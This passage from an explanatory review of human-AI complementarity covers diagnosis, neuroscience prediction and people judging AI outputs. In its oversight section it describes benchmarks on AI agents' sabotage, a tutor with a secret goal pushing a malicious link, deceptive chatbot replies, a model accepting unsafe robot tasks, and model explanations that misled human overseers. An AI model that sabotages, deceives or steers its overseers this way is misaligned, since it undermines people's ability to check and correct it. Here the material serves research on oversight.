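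S is the logarithm of the odds, so adding contributions to S multiplies the odds, as in Bayes' rule. With a weight of 0.02, an expert with a confidence of 80 multiplies the odds by e^1.6, or about 5. Without any model, this would give the expert's choice a probability of 83%. The weight is invented, but 83% is close to the experts' actual accuracy of 81.9% when their confidence was in the top third of the scale.

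As in any logistic regression, the fitted weights can shrink to account for evidence the expert and the model share, which limits double counting.

The weights also convert units, so a teammate's confidence doesn't have to be a probability. Yáñez and colleagues call a teammate calibrated if accuracy rises with confidence, which is a weaker requirement than strict calibration. Slider positions and perplexity differences can meet only this weaker requirement, but the regression can turn them into reasonable probabilities if the log odds of being right rise roughly in proportion to confidence.

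This coding will undervalue the answers of a teammate who is accurate but rates confidence almost at random. The researchers therefore tried adding a parameter for each teammate that can shrink all of that teammate's ratings towards the same value. This did not improve performance on BrainBench, and neither did letting one teammate's weight depend on another's answer.

### Teams with and without the human

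One human and three models can form fifteen teams, counting each individual as a team of one. Seven of these contain only models. To test a team, the researchers fitted the weights on 99 items, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for every item. Adding the human raised the accuracy of all seven model-only teams. Pairing a model with a human also worked better than pairing it with another model.

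The improvements are consistent but less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest (p < 0.0001 for adding the human). With 503 judgements, an accuracy of about 75% has a standard error of about two percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger because each model gives only 100 separate answers, which are repeated when items recur. The seven comparisons also share the same experts, items and models, so they are not independent. All three models are Llamas, and a second model from another developer might have helped more than another Llama.

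The benefit of adding a human depended on confidence. When the researchers set every confidence to 1, so that only the choices counted, teams with a human no longer reliably beat teams without one. This is expected for pairs, since a pair whose votes have fixed weights can't be more accurate than its better member.

The researchers also tested the rule on the distorted photographs of ImageNet-16H, with a different result. At the highest distortion, most of the five networks were more accurate than people, and adding a person improved every team of one or two networks. But removing confidence made no difference to the mixed teams. Yáñez and colleagues attribute this to the networks' probabilities, which were mostly near the top of the scale and so carried little information.

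That seems to conflict with the results of Steyvers and colleagues, who found on the same photographs that the network's confidence was the most valuable information. The way the regression codes confidence may explain the difference. In the paper's formula, a label's probability gets a minus sign unless the network ranked that label first. A runner-up with a probability of 40% therefore becomes −0.40 and a label with 1% becomes −0.01, which makes the runner-up look less likely. If the researchers' code does the same, it loses much of the information in the network's probabilities about its second and third choices. The problem doesn't affect BrainBench, because with only two options there is no runner-up to misrepresent.

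### Comparison with the Bayesian model

On BrainBench, the regression was more accurate than an adapted version of the Bayesian latent-correlation model in a comparison using six pairs, three with a human and three without. The preprint reports that the regression ran in a few seconds and the Bayesian model in 12 to 13 days. On the least distorted photographs, the two methods did equally well for pairs of a person and a network.

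The simpler method's win is surprising because the Bayesian model describes the dependence between teammates explicitly. Yáñez and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian model lost information when they reduced the experts' slider ratings to three levels to save computation. The sampling may also have been too short. The supplement lists three chains of 25 samples each, whereas such models usually need hundreds or thousands. So the comparison shows that the regression is a practical choice, but it is weak evidence against modelling the correlation.

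### The two conditions

According to Yáñez and colleagues, a team can beat its members only if the members' confidence tracks their accuracy and they make different errors. The experts' ratings met the first condition, as the rise from 63.2% to 81.9% shows, and so did the models' perplexity differences.

For the second, the researchers ranked the items by difficulty for each model and for the experts. The models' rankings resembled each other more than they resembled the experts'. But this comparison exaggerates the difference, because each item's difficulty for experts is based on only two to nine answers. That adds a lot of chance variation to the experts' ranking, which would lower its correlation with any other ranking. The better evidence that the errors differ is that adding a human improved the teams.

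Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee a gain if one teammate is much weaker than the other. For example, Yáñez and colleagues note that a teammate who is never wrong wouldn't benefit from a team.

### Merging ranked lists of diagnoses

BrainBench has only two possible answers, but in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined people and models on a task with tens of thousands. They used 2,133 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosing patients from written descriptions of their symptoms, history and test results. Physicians had submitted 40,762 responses, each either a single diagnosis or a ranked list. More than half of these physicians were still in training, but they performed about as well as the senior ones.

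The researchers gave the same cases to five language models (Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral Large) and asked each for a ranked list of its five most probable diagnoses. Each case's author had supplied the correct diagnosis, and a board of licensed professionals had checked it.

Merging free-text answers requires knowing which ones mean the same thing. Zöller and colleagues matched every diagnosis to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that groups synonyms under one code and includes more than 83,000 disorders. After standardising spelling and word forms, they found exact matches for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, they used a language model trained on medical text to find the entry closest in meaning.

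Each diagnosis then earns points from everyone who listed it. A first place is worth 1 point, a second place 1/2, a third place 1/3 and so on, multiplied by the weight of the physician or model. The totals determine the order of the merged list. Here is an invented case with one physician and two models:

| Diagnosis | Physician (weight 1.0) | Model A (weight 1.3) | Model B (weight 1.1) | Total |
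|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pericarditis | 1st: 1.00 | 2nd: 0.65 | 2nd: 0.55 | **2.20** |
| Heart attack | – | 1st: 1.30 | – | 1.30 |
| Aortic dissection | – | – | 1st: 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 2nd: 0.50 | 3rd: 0.43 | – | 0.93 |

Pericarditis wins although neither model put it first, because all three lists include it.

The ranks partly substitute for the confidence ratings used on BrainBench. Suppose the physician in the table works with Model A alone, and the physician's list doesn't include the model's first choice. The physician's first choice comes first in the merged list if the model ranked it second, third or fourth. If the model ranked it fifth or left it out, the model's first choice comes first. A physician can therefore promote a diagnosis that the stronger model listed, but can't get one that it left out to the top of the merged list without support from another list.

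The researchers learned the weights from one fifth of the cases and tested the merged lists on the rest, repeating this with different splits. Every weight starts at 1. When answers are scored as either right or wrong, each member that gets a training case right gains weight equal to the fraction of the group that got it wrong. In a group of four, the only member to get a case right gains 0.75, and no member gains weight if all four are right. This rewards members for being right when the others are not, as well as for general accuracy. Most physicians had diagnosed too few cases to have their own weight, so they all shared one. Learned weights usually did better than equal ones, but even with equal weights the mixed groups generally outperformed individual physicians and models.

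### What one model or one physician added

Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Combined, the five models outperformed 85% of physicians on the cases each physician had solved. Zöller and colleagues measured accuracy in several ways, including how often the correct diagnosis came first and how often it was among the top five. Their charts clearly show that merging improved accuracy, though they don't give percentages for the gains.

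Adding one model to a physician, or to a group of up to five physicians, consistently improved the result. Adding the best or second-best model helped more than adding another physician. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually helped slightly.

Adding one physician also improved every model and the combination of all five. The gain was largest for the weakest model and smallest for the strongest. Adding more physicians improved the results further. These patterns held in the five most common specialties in the data, including cardiology and neurology.

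The paper gives percentages for how often one side listed the correct diagnosis when the other had missed it, as ranges across the five models.

| Who left out the correct diagnosis | Share of all cases | Who listed it anyway | Share of the missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | 34–54% | One physician | 30–38% |
| A model | 34–54% | Five physicians together | 55–65% |
| One physician | 49% | A model | 31–51% |
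| Five physicians together | 22% | A model | 17–32% |

When a model missed the diagnosis, a single physician ranked it first in 20% to 26% of those cases. The models outperformed individual physicians, but five physicians together listed the correct diagnosis in 78% of all cases, compared with 66% for the model that missed the fewest.

These percentages allow a rough estimate of how often a physician and the best model both missed the diagnosis. If the model missed 34% of diagnoses and a physician caught 30% of those, both missed about 24% of all cases. The figures for cases that a physician missed give the same result. If their misses were unrelated, both would have missed about 17% of cases, so the correlation between their errors is about 0.3. At least one of the two lists included the correct diagnosis in about 76% of cases, so combining them could improve on the model alone by up to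 ten percentage points.

How much a rule gains by combining predictions depends partly on whether the wrong answers agree. In a yes-or-no task, two people who are both wrong must have given the same answer, and a vote will reinforce it. With thousands of possible diseases, wrong answers can differ. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they named the same diagnosis less often than two models that were both wrong. Error correlation doesn't capture this because it records only whether both were wrong, so a physician and a model can fail on many of the same cases without reinforcing the same wrong diagnosis in the merged list.

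Comparing individual physicians with models is slightly unfair to the physicians. They could stop after one diagnosis, while the models always had to name five, and a longer list is more likely to include the right one. This affects the figures in the table more than it affects the comparison of first choices, where most of the models still beat the average physician.

### Separate answers to written cases

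In both experiments, people answered without seeing a model's answers, and the researchers combined the human and model answers afterwards. The results therefore don't show whether physicians who see a model's list of diagnoses would make better decisions, or whether they would still name a disease the model missed.

The tasks were also simpler than the work they represent. A neuroscientist planning an experiment doesn't choose between two finished abstracts, one of which is known to be true. A physician has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, whereas the written cases contained enough information to support the correct diagnosis. Zöller and colleagues excluded cases with images and note that the platform's editors may favour instructive cases over very common or extremely difficult ones. They consider their gains an upper bound on what to expect in clinical practice. They also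 didn't examine treatment, so a missed cancer and a missed cold have equal weight in the results.

### Do stronger models still need the human?

The models in both experiments date from 2023 and early 2024, and no published study appears to have repeated either experiment with 2026 models. There is reason to expect that people would add less to these newer models, because the best of the five diagnostic models gained the least from adding a physician.

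The formula for two correlated predictors leads to the same expectation. On a two-choice task, a person who is right 70% of the time and whose evidence is uncorrelated with the model's can raise the accuracy of an 80% accurate model by 3.9 percentage points, but that of a 95% accurate model by only 0.8. At a latent correlation of 0.3, the gains fall to 1.3 points for the 80% model and almost nothing for the 95% model.

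Models have become better at both kinds of task. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) includes 351 neuroscience questions with four options each. GPT-5.4 answered 82.9% correctly, compared with 62.9% for the older GPT-4o and 53.2% for Llama 3.3, a later relative of the models that Yáñez and colleagues used. In medicine, epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in which OpenAI's o1 model consistently outperformed physicians, including on real emergency cases. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that Microsoft's system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. None of these results shows how much a rule could gain by adding the human answers.

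Emanuel and colleagues went further in *JAMA* in August 2026. According to Medical Economics, they argue that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also beats hybrids of the two, and that people assigned to correct its errors are likely to make the results worse. As a general claim about combining judgements, this conflicts with the diagnostic results, in which all four models that beat the average physician still improved when a rule added one physician's list. But their warning concerns people who can overrule the AI, such as a physician with the final say, who may reject a correct diagnosis. A rule with learned weights can instead give a weaker partner very little influence.

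## Small gains in judging AI outputs

Developers need to know whether an AI system's statements are accurate, its plans are safe and its replies are deceptive. Both people and other models can judge these things, and the models are often more accurate than workers hired online. Rishub Jain led or co-led three studies in 2025 and 2026 that tested whether people and a model together do better than the model alone. Most of the rules in these studies select one of the two answers instead of merging them. The simplest uses the human answer when the model's confidence is low.

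### A gain on fact-checking

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 1,918 sentences that Gemini models had written in reply to users. They built a model that searches the web and rates a sentence as accurate or not, and ran it 50 times per sentence. The most common rating was its answer, and the share of runs that gave that rating was its confidence. They also collected an average of 5.5 human ratings per sentence from 475 online workers and took a majority vote.

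The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the human majority on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, people did better, at 71.3% against 60.5%. Using the human answer for only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, which is complementarity. The size of such a gain is simple to work out:

gain = share of cases given to people × (people's accuracy on them − model's accuracy on them)

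Here that is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so this figure slightly overstates the gain, but a range of other thresholds also gave a gain.

### The same idea on more varied tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) combined answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with answers from 420 online workers without special expertise in the subjects. The 1,886 questions came from nine datasets. The results leave out one dataset, on which the model got over 98% right. The researchers used 40% of the remaining questions to calibrate confidence and tested the combination on the other 952. The human answer to each question was the majority vote of three workers.

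| Dataset and task | Questions | People | Model | Net questions gained by combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search: look up facts | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 3 |
| QuALITY: answer questions about long stories | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 0 |
| BIG-Bench: solve reasoning puzzles | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 0 |
| GPQA Diamond: answer graduate-level science questions | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam: answer expert academic questions | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 0 |
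| Hidden Agenda: spot an AI tutor with a secret goal | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 0 |
| SHADE-Arena: spot sabotage by an AI agent | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 0 |
| Web of Lies: spot an assistant defending falsehoods | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 0 |
| All | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 4 |

The best combination was right on 69.3% of the questions, four more questions than the model alone, for a gain of 0.4 percentage points. On 8.9% of the questions, the model was wrong and the people were right, so a combination that was right whenever either of them was would have scored about 78%. The best combination achieved less than a twentieth of that possible gain, and even this could be due to chance. The researchers estimate that their study had a 5.4% probability of detecting an effect this small, barely above the test's 5% false-alarm rate.

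### Opportunity, risk and shared errors

Shi and colleagues, whose 3,957 safety-related questions gave an error correlation of about 0.4, define two quantities that help to explain this result. The *opportunity* is the share of cases on which the person is right and the model wrong. The *risk* is the share on which the person is wrong and the model right. A rule that starts from the model's answers and gives some cases to the person has

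accuracy = model's accuracy + opportunity cases given to the person − risk cases given to the person

In the study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, the opportunity was 8.9%, and the two accuracies imply a risk of 27.9%. Giving people a random selection of questions would therefore have done about three times as much harm as good.

Both quantities shrink when errors overlap. Shi and colleagues measure the overlap with a covariance, which is the error correlation before scaling:

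C = P(both wrong) − P(person wrong) × P(model wrong)

opportunity = P(person right) × P(model wrong) − C

risk = P(person wrong) × P(model right) − C

If the errors of people and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had been unrelated, the opportunity would have been 0.625 × 0.347, or 21.7%. C reduced it by 9.0 points, to 12.7%.

Some of the opportunity is probably luck, which no rule could exploit, rather than people knowing something the model doesn't. On a question with two possible answers, a random guess would correct the model's mistakes half the time, and at least half of the questions in this study are of this kind. One dataset, Attune, asks which of two replies a user preferred. On its test questions, Sonnet was right 53.4% of the time and people 46.1%, both close to guessing. At least one of them was right on 70.4% of the questions, compared with the 75% expected from two independent random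 guesses. The researchers also kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, so the opportunity in everyday oversight may be smaller.

### Why the model's confidence was a poor guide

According to Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, the model's confidence was distributed similarly over right and wrong answers, so it couldn't show when to use the human answer. The AUROC results in their appendix are more mixed. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means confidence is uninformative. Every method of estimating confidence scored about 0.50 on the three deception datasets, but the best scored 0.81 on a pooled set of 191 low-confidence questions. Part of that higher score may come from telling easy datasets from hard ones, a problem Shi and colleagues point out with pooled figures like this.

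Knowing when the model is likely to be wrong is also not enough unless people do better than the model on those cases. Of the 191 low-confidence questions, 122 were in the test set. GPT-5-mini was right on 37.7% of those 122 and the human majority on 35.2%, so giving people all of them would have lowered accuracy. This is the clearest difference from the DeepMind study, where people were 10.8 points more accurate than the model on the cases they received.

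Several features of the DeepMind study probably contributed to its larger gain. Its only task was checking a sentence against the web, which a careful layperson can do, and with a single task, one threshold could suit all the cases. Its confidence scores came from 50 runs of a model built for that task, and its human answers pooled more votes. Much of the small gain in the later studies also came from factual questions. Three of the four extra questions that Xu, Dahmani and colleagues got right came from FACTS Search. On that dataset, Shi and colleagues improved on Sonnet by up to five points using unassisted people, but gained almost nothing with the more accurate Gemini 3 Flash.

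### More ways of choosing

The two 2026 studies share some questions from FACTS Search, SHADE-Arena and the BIG-Bench family of puzzles, but they don't share human answers. Shi and colleagues collected new answers in July and August 2026 and excluded the older ones. Including the older answers would have given unassisted people an advantage, with about seven votes per FACTS question against three for assisted people, because larger panels vote more accurately. The human results are therefore separate measurements, but a flaw in a shared dataset could affect both studies. For example, SHADE-Arena labels a transcript as innocent if the agent's sabotage didn't succeed, so a judge who notices a failed attempt may be marked wrong.

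Shi and colleagues tried many more rules. They measured a model's confidence by asking the model, by checking how much five sampled answers agreed, and by using two measures of how spread out those answers were. Some rules chose the more confident of the two sources, some used the human answer when the model's confidence fell below a threshold, and others used logistic regressions to predict which source would be right. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing, even the best rule for each combination scored an average of 0.3 points below the better single source.

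That average gives small datasets the same weight as large ones and includes weak confidence measures. Over all 3,163 test questions, using the answer from whichever was more confident, Sonnet or the unassisted people, did produce a small gain that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu, Dahmani and colleagues | Shi and colleagues (test questions, Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|---|
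| People alone | 80.6% | 49.9% | 64.6% |
| Model alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 67.0% |
| Combination with unassisted people | 89.3% | 69.3% | 67.9% |
| Either-right rate | Not reported | 77.8% | 79.1% |

Shi and colleagues tried three methods with Qwen 3.5 9B, a smaller model whose public weights gave them access to its internals, but none consistently beat the better source, human or model. They trained probes to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer was right, fine-tuned confidence estimators, and trained a router to predict from the question alone whether a person would do better.

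Another router used written rules. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues had noticed that people did well on simple lookups and on spotting social manipulation, while the model did better on technical threats and on questions that required linking several facts. Shi and colleagues gave these patterns to a language model and asked it to decide whether a person or the AI should answer each question. Across the eight datasets, this router scored on average about one point below the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The patterns apparently did not carry over to the new questions.

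Many of the missed corrections were in safety and deception tasks. On SafeAgentBench, which asks whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, Sonnet often accepted an unsafe task in all five samples. When all three people refused the task, the two confidence scores tied. The rule broke ties in the model's favor, which lost 39 human corrections. Repeated sampling can reveal a model's mistakes only when its answers vary.

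These confidence rules also ignore which answer each side gave, which a confusion matrix would use. On SafeAgentBench tasks with explicitly specified objects and actions, people refused and Sonnet accepted in 63 cases, and the people were right in 48. But a rule based on this pattern would mostly follow the people's answers. Refusing whenever either side refuses would be right in 50 of the 66 disagreements, compared with 49 for the people alone and 17 for Sonnet.

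Human confidence, measured by agreement among the three people, had an AUROC of 0.64, lower than that of either Sonnet's or Gemini's stated confidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly reports that the confidence of 36 people overseeing coding agents stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

### Showing people the model's answers

Another approach is to help people before they answer. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed 46 workers GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to each low-confidence question, with short explanations. On the 122 test questions, the accuracy of individual answers rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. The majority vote improved less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

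On questions the model got right by itself, individual accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On those it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from questions the model had answered correctly. Workers adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. The researchers conclude that people gained mainly by adopting correct suggestions and didn't become reliably better at overriding wrong ones. With so few questions, however, the difference between the two gains could also be due to chance.

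The researchers also had the model split questions into subtasks and pass the uncertain ones to people. This helped with looking up chains of facts but failed on all 17 deception questions. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model's ten subtasks were all about gardening, the topic of the lesson, and none covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

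Shi and colleagues adapted both methods. Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, with reasons but no confidence scores. Gemini divided questions into subtasks, explained their relevance and filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit. The table compares people's answers with each model's independent answers. The last two rows are calculated from the reported accuracies.

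| | Sonnet, people unassisted | Sonnet, people shown candidates | Gemini, people unassisted | Gemini, people given subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy overall | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| When the model was right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| When the model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| Error correlation | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

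Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. When people were shown Sonnet's candidates, their errors overlapped with Sonnet's about as much as Gemini's errors did. People given Gemini's subtasks were slightly more accurate, but the share of cases where at least one of the person and Gemini was right was lower than without assistance.

In one example, a chatbot gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted people correctly judged the second statement deceptive. The three assisted people saw Sonnet's candidates, which included both verdicts with a reason for each, and two of them chose "not deceptive". On Liar's Bench, the dataset containing this example, when Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but a correct alternative was listed, only 11% of those who picked a listed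 candidate chose the correct one. They couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so its written reasons probably persuaded them.

These comparisons don't prove that assistance caused the whole change, because the researchers can't show that they assigned people to the conditions at random. The assisting models also couldn't search the web, while the versions used for comparison could do so on two factual datasets. The lack of web search may partly explain why Sonnet's candidates lowered people's accuracy on FACTS by 26.3 points.

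People who worked through Gemini's subtasks also reported higher confidence, so the rules selected their answers more often, but without a gain in accuracy. Similarly, in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants using a new interface for checking an AI agent's work found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

The DeepMind study found a form of assistance that avoided this problem, at least initially. Jain and colleagues compared nine versions of their assistant on sentences where the model was unsure. When people saw the model's verdict with its reasoning or confidence, they did worse than unassisted people on the sentences it misjudged. When they saw only search results and selected quotations, they scored 79.3% where the model was right, compared with 71.3% unassisted. Where it was wrong, they scored 64.0%,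 compared with 61.5% unassisted, so the evidence did not appear to mislead them.

With majority votes from people who saw this evidence, the combination reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% in the earlier unassisted round. Practice may explain some of that difference, because many of the same people could take part again. In a later round, individuals working without assistance were 82.7% accurate on the full set, up from 75.1%, and the combination reached 90.3% with their unassisted votes. By then the evidence no longer helped on the cases given to people, and showing them the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

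## When the person does the combining

When people see a model's answer before giving their own, as they did with Sonnet's candidates, researchers can only infer how much weight the model's answer and the person's own judgment each received. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) infer these weights by modeling a person who adds up evidence imperfectly. They build on a model that Amin and colleagues, from the same group, published in February 2026.

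### Cues, overlap and trust

In the model, a question has two possible answers, and the person and the AI each have a set of cues, which are noisy pieces of evidence for one answer or the other. For a physics question, a cue might be a relevant law or the memory of a similar problem. The *overlap* is the share of the AI's cues that the person also has. If the AI has ten cues and the person has four of them, the overlap is 0.4.

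Each side adds up its cues as log odds, so a positive total favours one answer and a negative total the other. The more cues a side has, the greater its strength. A side with strength S is right with probability Φ(√(S/2)), which is 80.7% for a strength of 1.5 and 69.1% for a strength of 0.5. (This scale differs from the one used earlier for latent correlations, but for two equally strong sides the overlap equals the latent correlation.)

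The person decides by the sign of a weighted sum:

u × person's evidence + v × AI's evidence

The weights depend on two traits. *Awareness*, α, is the fraction of the true overlap that the person takes into account. *Trust*, β, scales the weight on the AI, with 1 meaning no discount. For strengths H (person) and A (AI) and overlap λ,

u = (H − αλA) / (H − α²λ²A)

v = β × H(1 − αλ) / (H − α²λ²A)

A person whose awareness is zero shows *correlation neglect*, treating the two sets of evidence as independent although they share cues. With full trust, both weights are then 1 and the person adds the totals. This counts the shared cues twice, as the confusion-matrix rule does when a model has already used the person's evidence.

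Someone with full awareness and full trust is, on average, at least as accurate as the better of the two sides. If assistance does harm, the cause must therefore be how the person uses the answer. Amin and colleagues write this as a subtraction, which holds exactly for scores such as squared error:

gain from assistance = value of the AI's new information − loss from misusing it

### When double counting changes a decision

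In the bear example, double counting two pieces of 4-to-1 evidence gave 94% but left the decision unchanged. Whenever the person and the AI are equally strong, double counting leaves the decision unchanged, whatever their evidence, because the correction shrinks both weights equally and so can't change the sign of the sum. If they share half their cues, for example, the correct weights are both 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds, which gives 86% instead of 94%.

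Now give the person a strength of 1.5, the AI a strength of 0.5, and make the overlap complete. The person has three equally strong cues, and the AI has one of those three. The correct weight on the AI is zero, and the person alone is right 80.7% of the time. Someone who adds the two totals has a signal-to-noise ratio of

(H + A) / √(2 × (H + A + 2λA)) = 2 / √6 = 0.816

and is right only 79.3% of the time. The shared cue now counts twice and the other two once each. If the shared cue favours "no" by 0.5 and the others favour "yes" by 0.4 each, the correct total favours "yes" by 0.3, but counting the shared cue twice gives "no" by 0.2.

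A loss of 1.4 percentage points compared with the person deciding alone is modest. It is about the largest loss that neglect can cause in this model, unless the person also gives the AI too much weight.

Equal strength protects the decision only if the two answers start out equally likely. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. But if the AI's flag only repeats the doctor's, because both rest on the same test result, the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who assumed the flags were independent would believe that five in six of the patients flagged twice were sick, and would treat about fourteen healthy people for each sick one. Kong and colleagues prove more generally that if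 ignoring the correlation makes a team worse than one of its members, uneven starting odds never correct this.

### Three regions

For someone with complete correlation neglect, Kong and colleagues work out whether the person alone, the person with the AI, or the AI alone is most accurate. The table applies their formulas to a person who is 80% accurate and trusts the AI fully.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
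|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Never | AI below 90% accurate | AI above 90% |
| 0.5 | Never | AI below 86% | AI above 86% |
| 0.7 | AI below 70% | AI between 70% and 83% | AI above 83% |
| 0.9 | AI below 77% | AI between 77% and 81% | AI above 81% |
| 1 | AI below 80% | Never | AI above 80% |

The middle region shrinks from both sides as the overlap grows. If the AI keeps improving and people don't change how they use it, the AI alone eventually does best at every overlap in the table.

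A stronger AI can also make the team less accurate. In the example with three cues, the team is right 80.7% of the time if the AI has none of them, 79.3% if it has one, 79.8% if it has two, and 80.7% again if it has all three. Accuracy drops with the first cue because that cue now counts twice while the other two count once. Once the AI has all three, every cue counts twice, so they are weighted equally again. According to the formula, strengthening the AI lowers the team's accuracy only while the AI has less than half the person's strength. If the AI is at least as good as the person, further improvement always helps the team, though the AI's own accuracy may rise faster.

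Distrust shrinks the region in which assistance from a weak, redundant AI does harm, but it also reduces the benefit of a strong one. At an overlap of 0.5, a person with full trust outperforms the AI until the AI's accuracy reaches 86%. With a trust of 0.285, which Kong and colleagues estimated from real users, the person outperforms the AI only until its accuracy reaches 83%.

### What people did with a chatbot

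That estimate comes from a dataset in *ChatBench*, for which Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave 396 multiple-choice questions to workers recruited online. The questions covered mathematics, physics and moral judgement and came from MMLU, a standard test for language models. Each worker could chat freely with either GPT-4o, then a strong OpenAI model, or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller one from Meta. Some went straight to the chatbot, while others first answered alone and rated their confidence.

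The public data cover 643 workers. Kong and colleagues analysed the 315 who had answered on their own first and whose chatbot had recommended a definite option, which gave 2,199 pairs of answers. Accuracy rose from 61.2% without help to 82.4% with it. The table breaks these results down by model, and some of its figures are calculated from the reported counts and accuracies.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
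|---|---|---|
| Gain over the unaided person | About 25 points | About 17 points |
| Person with the AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| The AI's recommendation | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Wrong recommendations after which the person was right | 38% | 33% |
| Right recommendations after which the person was wrong | 9% | 8% |
| Simulated rule with calibrated trust | 87.7% | 78.1% |

Workers treated the two models almost identically, so most of the difference in results comes from the models' accuracy. Workers would have done better by always accepting GPT-4o's recommendations. With Llama, the difference between the human-AI team and the AI alone could be due to chance.

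To estimate trust, the researchers converted each confidence rating into the accuracy of answers given with that rating, which ranged from 28.7% for "not confident" to 78.7% for "very confident". They measured the AI's evidence by how often it answered the question correctly in up to 50 separate runs. Workers gave this evidence 0.285 of the ideal weight (95% confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322).

"Undertrust" may be too strong for this. A worker saw one conversation, not 50 runs, and could not know how reliable the model was on that question. The estimate also depends on how the researchers cap the log odds when all the runs agree, which happened for 62% of observations. Different caps gave values from 0.22 to 0.37, all far below 1.

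The last row of the table shows what workers might gain from better-calibrated trust in the AI. When a worker and the AI disagreed, a simulated rule picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers. It did 2.6 points better than the workers but slightly worse than GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, probably because they could read the model's reasoning and spot mistakes in it.

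Awareness of overlap was much harder to measure. One method estimated it at 0.315 and another at 1, the highest value allowed, and Kong and colleagues accept that their data identify it only weakly. They still reject complete neglect of the overlap, partly because setting awareness to zero made the model's fit 141 times worse. But setting awareness to zero also fixes the weight on the person's own evidence at exactly 1, so a weight that differed from 1 for any other reason would look like awareness.

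The overlap was small by the paper's preferred method, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. It was highest in mathematics, at 0.20, and about zero in moral judgement. With so few shared cues, even ignoring the overlap completely would do little harm, so ChatBench is a better test of trust than of double counting.

Some failures happened before the person had an answer to weigh. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which people got a question wrong with GPT-4o's help, even though the model always got that question right by itself. The model had given the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. Often the person had asked a slightly different question or left out essential information. Kong and colleagues excluded conversations without a definite recommendation, so their results omit part of this problem.

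### Double counting among radiologists

Stronger evidence of correlation neglect comes from radiology, where the radiologist and the AI look at the same image. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first issued in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities. They scored the radiologists against the pooled opinion of five chest specialists, since many of the conditions have no definitive test.

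The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its probabilities, they moved their own estimates closer to them, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the AI's prediction improved accuracy when it gave a condition a very low probability, but reduced accuracy when the probability was intermediate. Giving radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve their accuracy.

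A Bayesian with correct beliefs would not do worse after seeing an uncertain prediction, but someone who ignores the overlap between the prediction and their own evidence can. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist estimates a 40% chance that one patient has it, while an AI estimates 30%. If both are relying on the same shadow on the same X-ray, the AI's lower figure is a reason for the radiologist to lower their estimate a little. But 30% is well above the 10% base rate, so if the radiologist treats it as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by almost four and raises their estimate to 72%.

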